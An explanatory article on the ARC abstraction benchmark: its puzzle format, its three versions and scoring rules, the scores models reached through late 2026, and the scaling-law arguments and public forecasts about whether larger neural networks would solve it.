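# Whether scaling up large neural networks solves abstraction tasks

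## The ARC puzzles, the meanings of scaling, and the question

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles that test how well people and machines solve unfamiliar problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. Most people can do this without practice. Early language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict text, mostly failed.

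From 2020 on, ARC was a regular example in an argument about neural networks, the systems of adjustable numbers ("weights") on which language models run. Many people expected that larger models like those in OpenAI's GPT series would soon solve the puzzles. Others replied that neural networks would first need a way to handle symbol-like entities. Most of the puzzles have since been solved. In December 2026, the winning entry in the ARC Prize, a yearly competition, solved 91.25% of a hidden set of puzzles from ARC's second version, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. This settles only part of the argument, because the two sides disagreed about several things at once.

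### An example puzzle

The puzzle below has the ARC format but does not come from any ARC set. Each letter stands for a coloured cell (B blue, G green, Y yellow, R red) and each dot for a black one.

```
        PAIR 1          PAIR 2          PAIR 3          TEST

Input   B B . . . .     . . . . . B     Y Y Y . . .     Y Y . . . . .
        B B . . G .     Y Y Y . . B     . . . . G G     . . . G G . .
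        B B . . G .     Y Y Y . . B     . . . . G G     . . G G G . B
        . . . . . .     . . . . . .     . . . . G G     . . . G . . B


. . . . . . B

Output  R R . . . .     . . . . . B     Y Y Y . . .     ?
        R R . . G .     R R R . . B     . . . . R R
        R R . . G .     R R R . . B     . . . . R R
        . . . . . .     . . . . . .     . . . . R R
```

The first pair fits many rules. The shape that turns red could be the blue one, the tallest, the leftmost or the largest. In the second pair, the tallest shape is blue and stays blue, which rules out the first two. The yellow block that turns red is both the leftmost shape and the largest. The third pair separates these two rules, because the yellow bar on the left keeps its colour and the green block on the right, with twice as many cells, turns red. The rule is therefore "turn the largest shape red", and in the test grid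 it applies to the six green cells in the middle. A solver that had settled on "leftmost" after two pairs would colour the yellow cells and fail.

A solver gets no partial credit. It has to build the whole output grid, choosing its height and width and the colour of every cell, and one wrong cell out of 35 makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three tries per test grid in 2019, and the competitions now allow two. A score on the original ARC is the share of puzzles that a solver gets right.

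The rule in the example applies to a role, "largest shape", which a blue block fills in one pair, a yellow block in another and a green block in the last. A role that different objects can fill is roughly what the doubters meant by a symbol.

Other ARC puzzles have different rules. One of Chollet's examples asks for a diagonal line that rebounds off a red obstacle, and another asks for the shape that appears most often. All the puzzles presuppose the same small stock of knowledge, which Chollet took from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what humans know innately or nearly so. A solver may assume that grids contain objects, which hold together, persist when something hides part of them, and affect one another by contact. It may also assume that some things pursue goals. It needs to count, compare and add quantities up to about ten, and to understand elementary geometry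 such as symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles exclude language and learned signs such as arrows. The example puzzle requires very little of this knowledge, since a solver must divide the grid into objects and compare their sizes.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet built the puzzles to accompany his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the tasks differed from that experience. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

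The definition separates intelligence from skill, and chess illustrates Chollet's reason. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and their skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is not good evidence of this, because its developers may have built in the knowledge or trained it on as many games as it needed. Chollet argued that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system any level of skill without making it better at learning. He presented his definition of intelligence as one that leads to useful tests, not as the only correct one.

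The formal version of the theory splits a learner into an "intelligent system" and the "skill program" it produces. In the example puzzle, the skill program is the rule "turn the largest shape red" in a form that works on other grids. The intelligence lies in the process that inferred this rule from three example pairs. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether AI models can reuse the rules they infer, likewise treats the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill.

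Several features of ARC are meant to stop developers from achieving high scores through practice alone. Every evaluation puzzle has its own logic, which the solver and its developer are assumed not to know beforehand. Each puzzle has few examples, an average of 3.3 in the original set. People designed most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer who reverse-engineered a puzzle-generating program could solve all of its output at once. Chollet also kept part of the evaluation set secret, and held that a test of intelligence should avoid tasks for which anyone can produce new training data at will.

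An ARC score does not measure everything in Chollet's definition, though. ARC controls how much experience a solver gets within a puzzle, but not what it learned beforehand. A large language model was trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and all of that counts as prior knowledge or experience under Chollet's definition. A high score is evidence of efficient learning only to the extent that this training did not already supply the rules. How far it did is one of the main disagreements about the recent scores.

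### Three versions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the benchmark under the name ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence". The benchmark has three versions.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Form | Static grid puzzles | Static grid puzzles with more rules per puzzle | Small games without instructions |
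| Largest grid | 30 × 30 | 30 × 30 | 64 × 64 |
| Colours | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Worked examples | Usually 2 to 5 | Usually 2 to 5 | None |
| Public tasks | 400 training, 400 evaluation | Training and evaluation sets | 25 games |
| Semi-private tasks | 100 | 120 | 55 games |
| Private tasks | 100 | 120 | 55 games |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the second version, kept the format but made the puzzles denser, with larger grids, more objects and rules that interact. In a harder version of the example puzzle, the largest shape might turn red if there is a grey mark in one corner, and the smallest if there is not. Another puzzle might include a key, a strip of small blocks showing that shapes with one hole turn blue and shapes with two holes turn green. The solver would have to work out what the key means before recolouring anything. Chollet and colleagues had found that symbols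 defined within a puzzle were a major difficulty for the AI systems of the time.

People find these puzzles solvable but not trivial. At least two members of the public solved each one, and about three quarters of human attempts succeeded. The same team reported an average time of 2.7 minutes per puzzle. The foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives a longer time of about five minutes, compared with half a minute for a puzzle from the first version.

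ARC-AGI-3 drops the examples. The player gets a grid and a few possible actions (up to five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell) but is not told the rules or the goal. A game version of the example puzzle would show some shapes and accept clicks. The player would have to discover that a click changes a shape's colour and that the level ends once the largest shape is red. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers assume much the same knowledge as before, plus simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and they ruled out letters, numerals and conventions like green for "go".

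### Why scores on different sets do not compare

For each version, ARC Prize sorts the tasks by who can see them. Anyone can download the public tasks, so they may turn up in a model's training data. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private tasks, but it sends them to commercial models through the developers' servers. According to its testing policy, it requires those developers to keep none of the data but acknowledges that some could leak over time. ARC Prize shares the private tasks with very few parties and uses them for the competition, where entries run without internet access.

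One reason for caution is that the sets differ in difficulty. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), a report on that year's competition, lists the same systems' scores on two sets of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, solved 21% of the public evaluation puzzles and 14% of the semi-private ones. A system by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues fell from 62.8% to 47.5%, whereas one by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. So no fixed adjustment converts a public score into a semi-private one.

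The direction of the gap also changes between versions. ARC Prize describes the public tasks as easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 and about equal in ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3, the April 2026 paper described the public games as easier by design, but the foundation's testing policy now describes them as harder.

Test conditions also vary. In 2024 a competition entry could use about $10 of computing, while entries on the separate leaderboard for commercial models could spend up to $10,000. For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation reports results from two harnesses, which are the software that passes the task to a model and carries out its moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the provider adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records a gap of more than 35 points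 between the two harnesses for the same model.

Even the private set becomes less reliable with reuse, because each score returned to entrants reveals a little about the hidden puzzles. Four competitions used the same 100 private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores in total.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

In the third version, the percentage score measures how few actions a player needs instead of the share of tasks solved, in line with Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency. For each completed level, the scorer divides the human number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. If the human reference is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 earns 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Without the squaring, these scores would be 50% and 10%, and the designers wanted to penalize wasteful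 play more heavily than that.

The human reference is the "upper median" player. About ten members of the public play each game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks those who finished it by number of actions and takes the middle player, or whichever of the middle two used more actions. *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives third place as the reference for both four and five players.

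At the launch in March 2026 the reference was the second-best of ten players, as the news site The Decoder described, and a level could earn at most 100%. ARC Prize explained in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* why it changed both rules within weeks. One lucky early choice could set a bar that no amount of good reasoning would reach. And a player who beat the reference by a wide margin on every level but one still ended up below 100%. A level can now earn up to 115%. (The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%, but the text of the paper and the scoring page both give 115%.)

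Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count more, and the score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. For example, in a five-level game where the human reference is 10 actions per level, a model that needs 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth earns (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 32%. With perfect play on those four levels, it would have earned 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

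The foundation stops an official run once a model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest credit for a finished level is about 4%, and the 1% case above mainly illustrates the formula. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at any length between moves without lowering its score. A score of 100% means that a model completed every level about as efficiently as a typical successful first-time player, or better, but it doesn't measure how much computation the model used. Scores on this version can't sensibly be compared with percentages from the first two.

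### Three things called scaling

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters (also called weights), training data or computation without changing the method. In discussions of ARC, the word refers to increases in three different resources.

Scaling originally meant scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers do this by increasing the size of the network, the size of the collection and the amount of computation together. Chollet and colleagues put the growth of such models between 2020 and early 2024 at more than 10,000-fold. Pretraining produces a base model, which answers directly. People who said in 2020 that scale would solve ARC generally meant scaling pretraining, since the other two kinds of scaling came into wide use later.

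Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model works through problems whose answers a computer can check, writing out long chains of thought, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. The result is called a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first prominent examples, in late 2024. Developers can scale this stage too, with more problems, more attempts and more computation. ARC puzzles have checkable answers, so developers can also train models on ARC-style puzzles.

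Test-time compute is the compute a system uses while solving a puzzle. The weights stay fixed, but more compute lets the model write a longer chain of thought or make more attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google systems on the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro solved it with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or piece of a word), while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Unlike training compute, test-time compute is needed again for every puzzle, and almost any method that searches for answers improves with more search. In their 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's method, which has a language model write candidate programs and tests them on the examples, could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 with about 100 million programs per puzzle. They concluded that a score reflects both a method and its compute budget.

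On the example puzzle, a base model with more pretraining might recognise the pattern at once because its training data included many texts about largest and smallest things. Reinforcement learning might train the model to test the rule "leftmost" against the third pair before answering. More test-time compute would let the same model try twenty candidate rules instead of two.

The difference matters when somebody credits scale with the result. Adding reinforcement learning to a model that had only pretraining is a change of method, but doing more of it after that is scaling. One person can therefore say that scale solved ARC, meaning reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, while another says that scale failed, meaning pretraining, and both may be right about the facts.

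### The question in three parts

Whether scaling up neural networks solves ARC is at least three questions, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

A network can solve a kind of puzzle in principle if some setting of its weights gives the right output for every puzzle of that kind, regardless of how anyone would find that setting. Such a setting exists for the example puzzle, because a programmer could set the weights by hand so that the network counts cells and recolours the winner. In practice, though, training may never find such a setting.

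Whether size alone is enough to solve abstraction tasks depends on which rules training finds. Thousands of training puzzles might have the largest shape nearly always in the leftmost position. A network could then learn the rule "leftmost" when the right rule is "largest", and a larger network trained on more such puzzles could learn the wrong rule more firmly. Or the few exceptions could be enough for the larger network to learn the right rule. Theorems about what networks can represent do not settle which outcome occurs, but experiments that vary only size could. Commercial models seldom allow such a comparison because their developers tend to change the data, the training method and the size together.

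A forecast that scaling will soon solve the ARC puzzles needs a date and a target score. The ARC Prize set the threshold for its main award at 85% on the private set, while the first two people to try the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. A forecast that doesn't specify the version, test set and budget can be true on one reading and false on another. Even if the puzzles are solved in the predicted year, the cause could be a better training method rather than scaling.

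## Scores on ARC from 2019 to December 2026

In 2020 GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, solved almost none of the ARC puzzles. By November 2026 ten models from three companies had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The best model had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and, under one of the two harnesses, 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Almost all of the improvement came after mid-2024.

This section covers the scores of general-purpose models, which companies build for any kind of work and ARC Prize tests on the semi-private tasks. Competition entries are recorded separately. Teams build them only for ARC and run them offline on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests, with a compute budget of $50 for 120 puzzles according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 82 approaches by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, reports that the best entry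 scored 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. For 2026, Faisal gives 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The table gives scores on the semi-private puzzles, with the price per puzzle where ARC Prize or a later report stated one. Scores from June 2026 on come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that seems to date each score by the model's release.

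| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | — | — | — |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, largest budget | 87.5% | about $4,500 | — | — |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 (high effort) | 65.7% | $0.51 | 9.9% | $0.73 |
| Aug 2025 | Grok 4 | about 68% | about $1 | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | — | — | 37.6% | $2.20 |
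| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 54.2% | — |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 68.8% | — |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | $7.17 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | — | 89.2% | — |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | — | 92.5% | — |
| Jul 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | — | 95.0% | — |
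| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | — | 95.8% | — |

Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose little in the benchmark's first five years, even as the models grew. Base models of the GPT-4 generation mostly scored below 10%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14% was a good result for its time.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published scores for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The preview scored 75.7% on one compute budget and 87.5% on a much larger one. Vahdati and colleagues quote a cost of about $4,500 per puzzle, which applies to the larger budget.

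The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored lower than the preview. The preview still led in August, when GPT-5 and Grok 4 were both below 70%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. But GPT-5 cost only 51 cents per puzzle, and the lower price was the bigger change for paying users. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro passed the preview's best score at about 1/390 of the price.

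Prices kept falling. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a score of 89.0% at two cents per puzzle in July 2026. Within 19 months, the price of a score in the high eighties fell by a factor of roughly 225,000.

The top scores have plateaued. Ten entries in the *Results* list scored exactly 98.5%, and none scored higher. The set has 100 puzzles, so each of these models lost one and a half points. (A model can earn half a point on a puzzle with two test grids by getting only one right, and a few ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have two.) The identical scores suggest that one or two puzzles are unusually hard or perhaps faulty, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

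Not every recent model is near the ceiling. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025, and IntuitionLabs, a company that tracks the benchmark on its blog, recorded no system above 5% in the early months. By August, Grok 4 had scored about 16%. OpenAI's data sheet lists 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 52.9% for the next release, GPT-5.2 Thinking.

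In its review of the year on 5 December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) named Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model, with a score of 37.6%. The review also listed a higher score from Poetiq, a startup that had wrapped Google's Gemini 3 Pro in software that made it revise its answers. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, and its cost per puzzle from 81 cents to about $31.

Two months later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% without an outside wrapper. Later gains look small only because few unsolved puzzles remain. Each of the 120 puzzles is worth 0.83 percentage points, so GPT-6.2's 95.8% corresponds to 115 puzzles and GPT-6's 95.0% to 114.

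Small gaps like that one are mostly noise. ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, and a rerun can change which puzzles a model solves. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists results for the same model at two levels of reasoning effort on the 120 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The model solved eight puzzles only at the higher level and three only at the lower level.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026. The June date in the table is therefore the model's release date, and the 98.5% score came later.

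### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize previewed the third version of ARC in July 2025 with six games. The best AI system was StochasticGoose, which was built for the purpose and scored 12.58%. ARC Prize released the full version on 25 March 2026, and every model scored close to zero on it.

The table below covers the semi-private games. Until September, ARC Prize published one official score per model, measured using a harness with no developer-specific features. The "standard" column shows those scores.

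| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | — |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | — |
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | — |
| Mar 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | — |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% (about $10,000) | — |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | — |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (high effort) | 30.2% | — |
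| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not labelled) |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Slow play alone doesn't explain the March scores reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Even the slowest finished level earns about 4%, so a score under 1% means the model left most of the games unfinished.

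ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores in the same range for the next two models. GPT-5.5's run cost about $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in July. Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that score both scandalously bad and scandalously good. It was about 18 times GPT-5.5's score from three months earlier, but people found the games fairly easy.

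Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the record about two weeks later, and a dispute followed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games when two settings let it keep its reasoning between moves, roughly triple the 13.3% it scored on those games with the official harness. Press coverage compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%, but those two scores came from a different set of games.

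According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet answered that general-purpose settings open to every customer were acceptable as long as ARC Prize reported them and their cost. In September, ARC Prize began publishing two scores per model.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model with scores under both the standard harness and a provider adapter. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort under each. With the provider adapter, its score varied little with effort, from 96.7% to 99.9%. With the standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. Oddly, the model scored 35.2% with no extended reasoning, more than at low effort. Each of the twelve runs cost more than $17,000, although the testing policy caps a run at $10,000.

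The November models raised the adapter score to 100%, so only the standard harness still has room for improvement. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points under the standard harness but trails it slightly in the *Results* list. That list doesn't label the harness for its ARC-AGI-3 scores, but its figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores that Faisal gives. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is so far above its standard score that it presumably came from the adapter too. The list also gives Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1%.

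Among models below the top, scores still differ by a much larger ratio on ARC-AGI-3 than on the first two versions. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0%, 57.5% and 0.42%.

### What people score

ARC Prize describes every version as fully solvable by people. The claim is true of groups, and an individual usually does worse.

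Chollet and colleagues report that the two people who scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1 solved every private puzzle between them. They may have been better than most people, since Vahdati and colleagues cite a New York University study in which the average worker hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, solved 77% of a set of public puzzles.

More than 400 test-takers averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2, although at least two people solved each puzzle. A human score of 100% in a table is therefore a panel's combined score.

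Models have passed the average individual's score on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but none has yet matched the human panel on either. The o3 preview scored above the Mechanical Turk average on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, though at a very high cost per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the 60% human average on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026.

The human reference for ARC-AGI-3 comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill. With the provider adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

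ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people do. Its designers had expected even a model that could finish a game to need much more exploration than a person.

The average person scores below 100% on this version because the scoring rule penalizes slow or unfinished play far more than it rewards fast play. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low number because it was defending its model's results, but the scoring rule makes an average well under 100% likely. If the estimate also holds for the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra already scored higher than the average tester under the standard harness.

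People still cost less per game than Astra. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or roughly $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize also estimated the cost of the electricity a brain would use at less than a tenth of a cent per game.

### How long each version lasted

A score of 90% is a reasonable mark for near-saturation, since few puzzles then remain to separate the best models.

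| Version | Release | A general-purpose model at 90% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | about 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | July 2026 at the latest (GPT-5.6) | about 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | March 2026 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | about 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | Not yet; best 81.2% | over 8 months |

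How long each benchmark took to beat depends on the score chosen as the threshold. At 85%, the competition's own threshold, ARC-AGI-1 took five years, with the o3 preview passing it in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 took somewhere between eleven and fifteen months.

Accelerating progress probably explains some of the shrinkage in these times, but the three benchmarks did not start under equal conditions. For most of ARC-AGI-1's history, the large companies paid it little public attention. ARC Prize observed in December 2025 that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all begun reporting ARC scores with their new models over the previous year. ARC-AGI-2 appeared three months after o3, when reasoning models were already improving quickly. ARC-AGI-3 had been in public preview since July 2025, and measured from then it lasted nearly fourteen months under the adapter, close to the figure for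 ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize is building a fourth version, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is planned for the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

### Dates without causes

A list of scores shows what a model could do by a certain month under stated conditions. It is poor evidence of what caused those scores, and the survey by Vahdati and colleagues shows how easily a causal claim can be included with them.

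As of February 2026, researchers had found that every family of methods, from program search to large neural networks, scored two to three times higher on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2. They took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", meaning the ability to handle new combinations of parts that a system learned separately. That was a reasonable interpretation of the scores they had, but by November GPT-6.2 lost less than three points between the two versions. Weaker models still show a large drop. Beam 1.0, from the company Reflection, fell from 74.0% to 23.5%.

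The scores are equally consistent with two explanations. There may have been a real limit to what scaling could achieve, which a change in training removed, or there may never have been such a limit and ARC-AGI-2 was simply harder.

ARC Prize often runs the same model at several levels of reasoning effort, which provides a controlled comparison. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort, 56% at high and 61.4% at maximum. The weights were the same, so the extra reasoning very likely accounts for most of the difference. The list has no two models that differ only in network size or only in the amount of pretraining text. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored three times as high as GPT-5.1 on ARC-AGI-2, and the scores are equally consistent with a larger network, better training data, more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

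## Forecasts about ARC and the reasoning behind them

People who expected larger models to solve ARC could cite measurements showing that larger language models predict text better than smaller ones, by an amount that a short formula gives in advance. Most doubters accepted this but denied that better text prediction would lead to an ability to work out unfamiliar rules. Most forecasts about ARC depend on whether the forecaster thinks it would.

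### The scaling law

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss measures how poorly those probabilities predict the text. Researchers compute the loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a test text, then averaging the results. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

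Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that when there was enough training text, the loss followed a power law:

```
loss = (Nc / N)^0.076
```

N is the number of parameters. Nc is a constant that depends on details such as the token vocabulary, and it cancels out when comparing two model sizes. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a 16% reduction.

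| Parameters | Loss, relative to the smaller model | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.95 | 5% |
| 10 times | 0.84 | 16% |
| 100 times | 0.70 | 30% |
| 1,000 times | 0.59 | 41% |
| about 9,000 times | 0.50 | 50% |

Each tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining loss, so the gains continue but require more and more resources. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws to the other resources. Ten times the training text cuts the loss by about 20%, and ten times the training compute, used in the best way, cuts it by about 11%. They calculated that most of the extra compute should go into larger models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to models as large as GPT-3.

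The researchers saw no bend at the upper end of the curve, though they noted that it has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats such scaling laws as local fits rather than theorems, with slopes that can differ between regimes.

Two further findings, neither about puzzles, suggested that increasing a model's size improved more than rote prediction. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given loss, and their loss on other kinds of text improved roughly in line with their loss on the kind they had trained on.

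### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, drew a much larger conclusion soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern described a strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence before scaling it.

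The argument for the strong version is based on what a model must learn to lower its loss, which Gwern measured in bits per character. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning words and punctuation to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People who predict the same kind of text reach about 0.7. The remaining gap between a good model and a person must then come from hard cases, such as knowing that ice cream put in a freezer does not melt. A model that closed the whole gap would have to understand such things.

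Gwern also addressed the objection that a model might reach a low loss by memorising. Storing a few sums takes less room than storing a general method of addition, but when the training text contains an enormous number of sums, a list of them takes far more room than the method. With enough text, the simplest model that predicts the sums well is therefore one that can add. Gwern thought the same pressure would eventually produce a general ability to learn new tasks.

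GPT-3 seemed to have the beginnings of this ability, since it could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. ARC puzzles also present a task through a few examples, and Gwern suggested measuring GPT-3's new flexibility with something like ARC. The essay did not forecast a date or score.

Gwern also listed reasons the argument might fail. The signal from hard cases might be so faint that a model would need more text than exists. The model might use its capacity to absorb facts and never learn to reason, or abstraction might require an entirely different architecture. Gwern answered "I don't know" to the question of what larger models would learn.

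Gwern's essay probably miscalculates the fall in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Gwern put GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73 and concluded that the loss had halved, but the first number is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about 25%. That is close to the 30% fall that the 2020 law predicts for GPT-3's 117-fold increase in parameters. GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss than Gwern thought, which is encouraging for scaling but makes the abilities harder to predict from the loss.

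Two years later, Gwern, in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, wrote that the curves still had not bent.

### Alexander's bets with Vitor and Marcus

The blogger Scott Alexander inferred from past failures that whatever a model got wrong, a bigger one would get right within a year or two. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis had published lists of simple prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. For example, when a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It correctly answered five to seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marked them, and scored 4.5 out of 6 on those the original GPT-3 had failed.

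Davis pointed out that Alexander had retried only the prompts that the older model failed, so he couldn't have noticed any answers that had become worse. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, reported that across his and Davis's full set of questions the improvement was much smaller and some answers had become worse. He mainly objected that better answers came from larger stores of text and that the models still had no internal model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected the same result.

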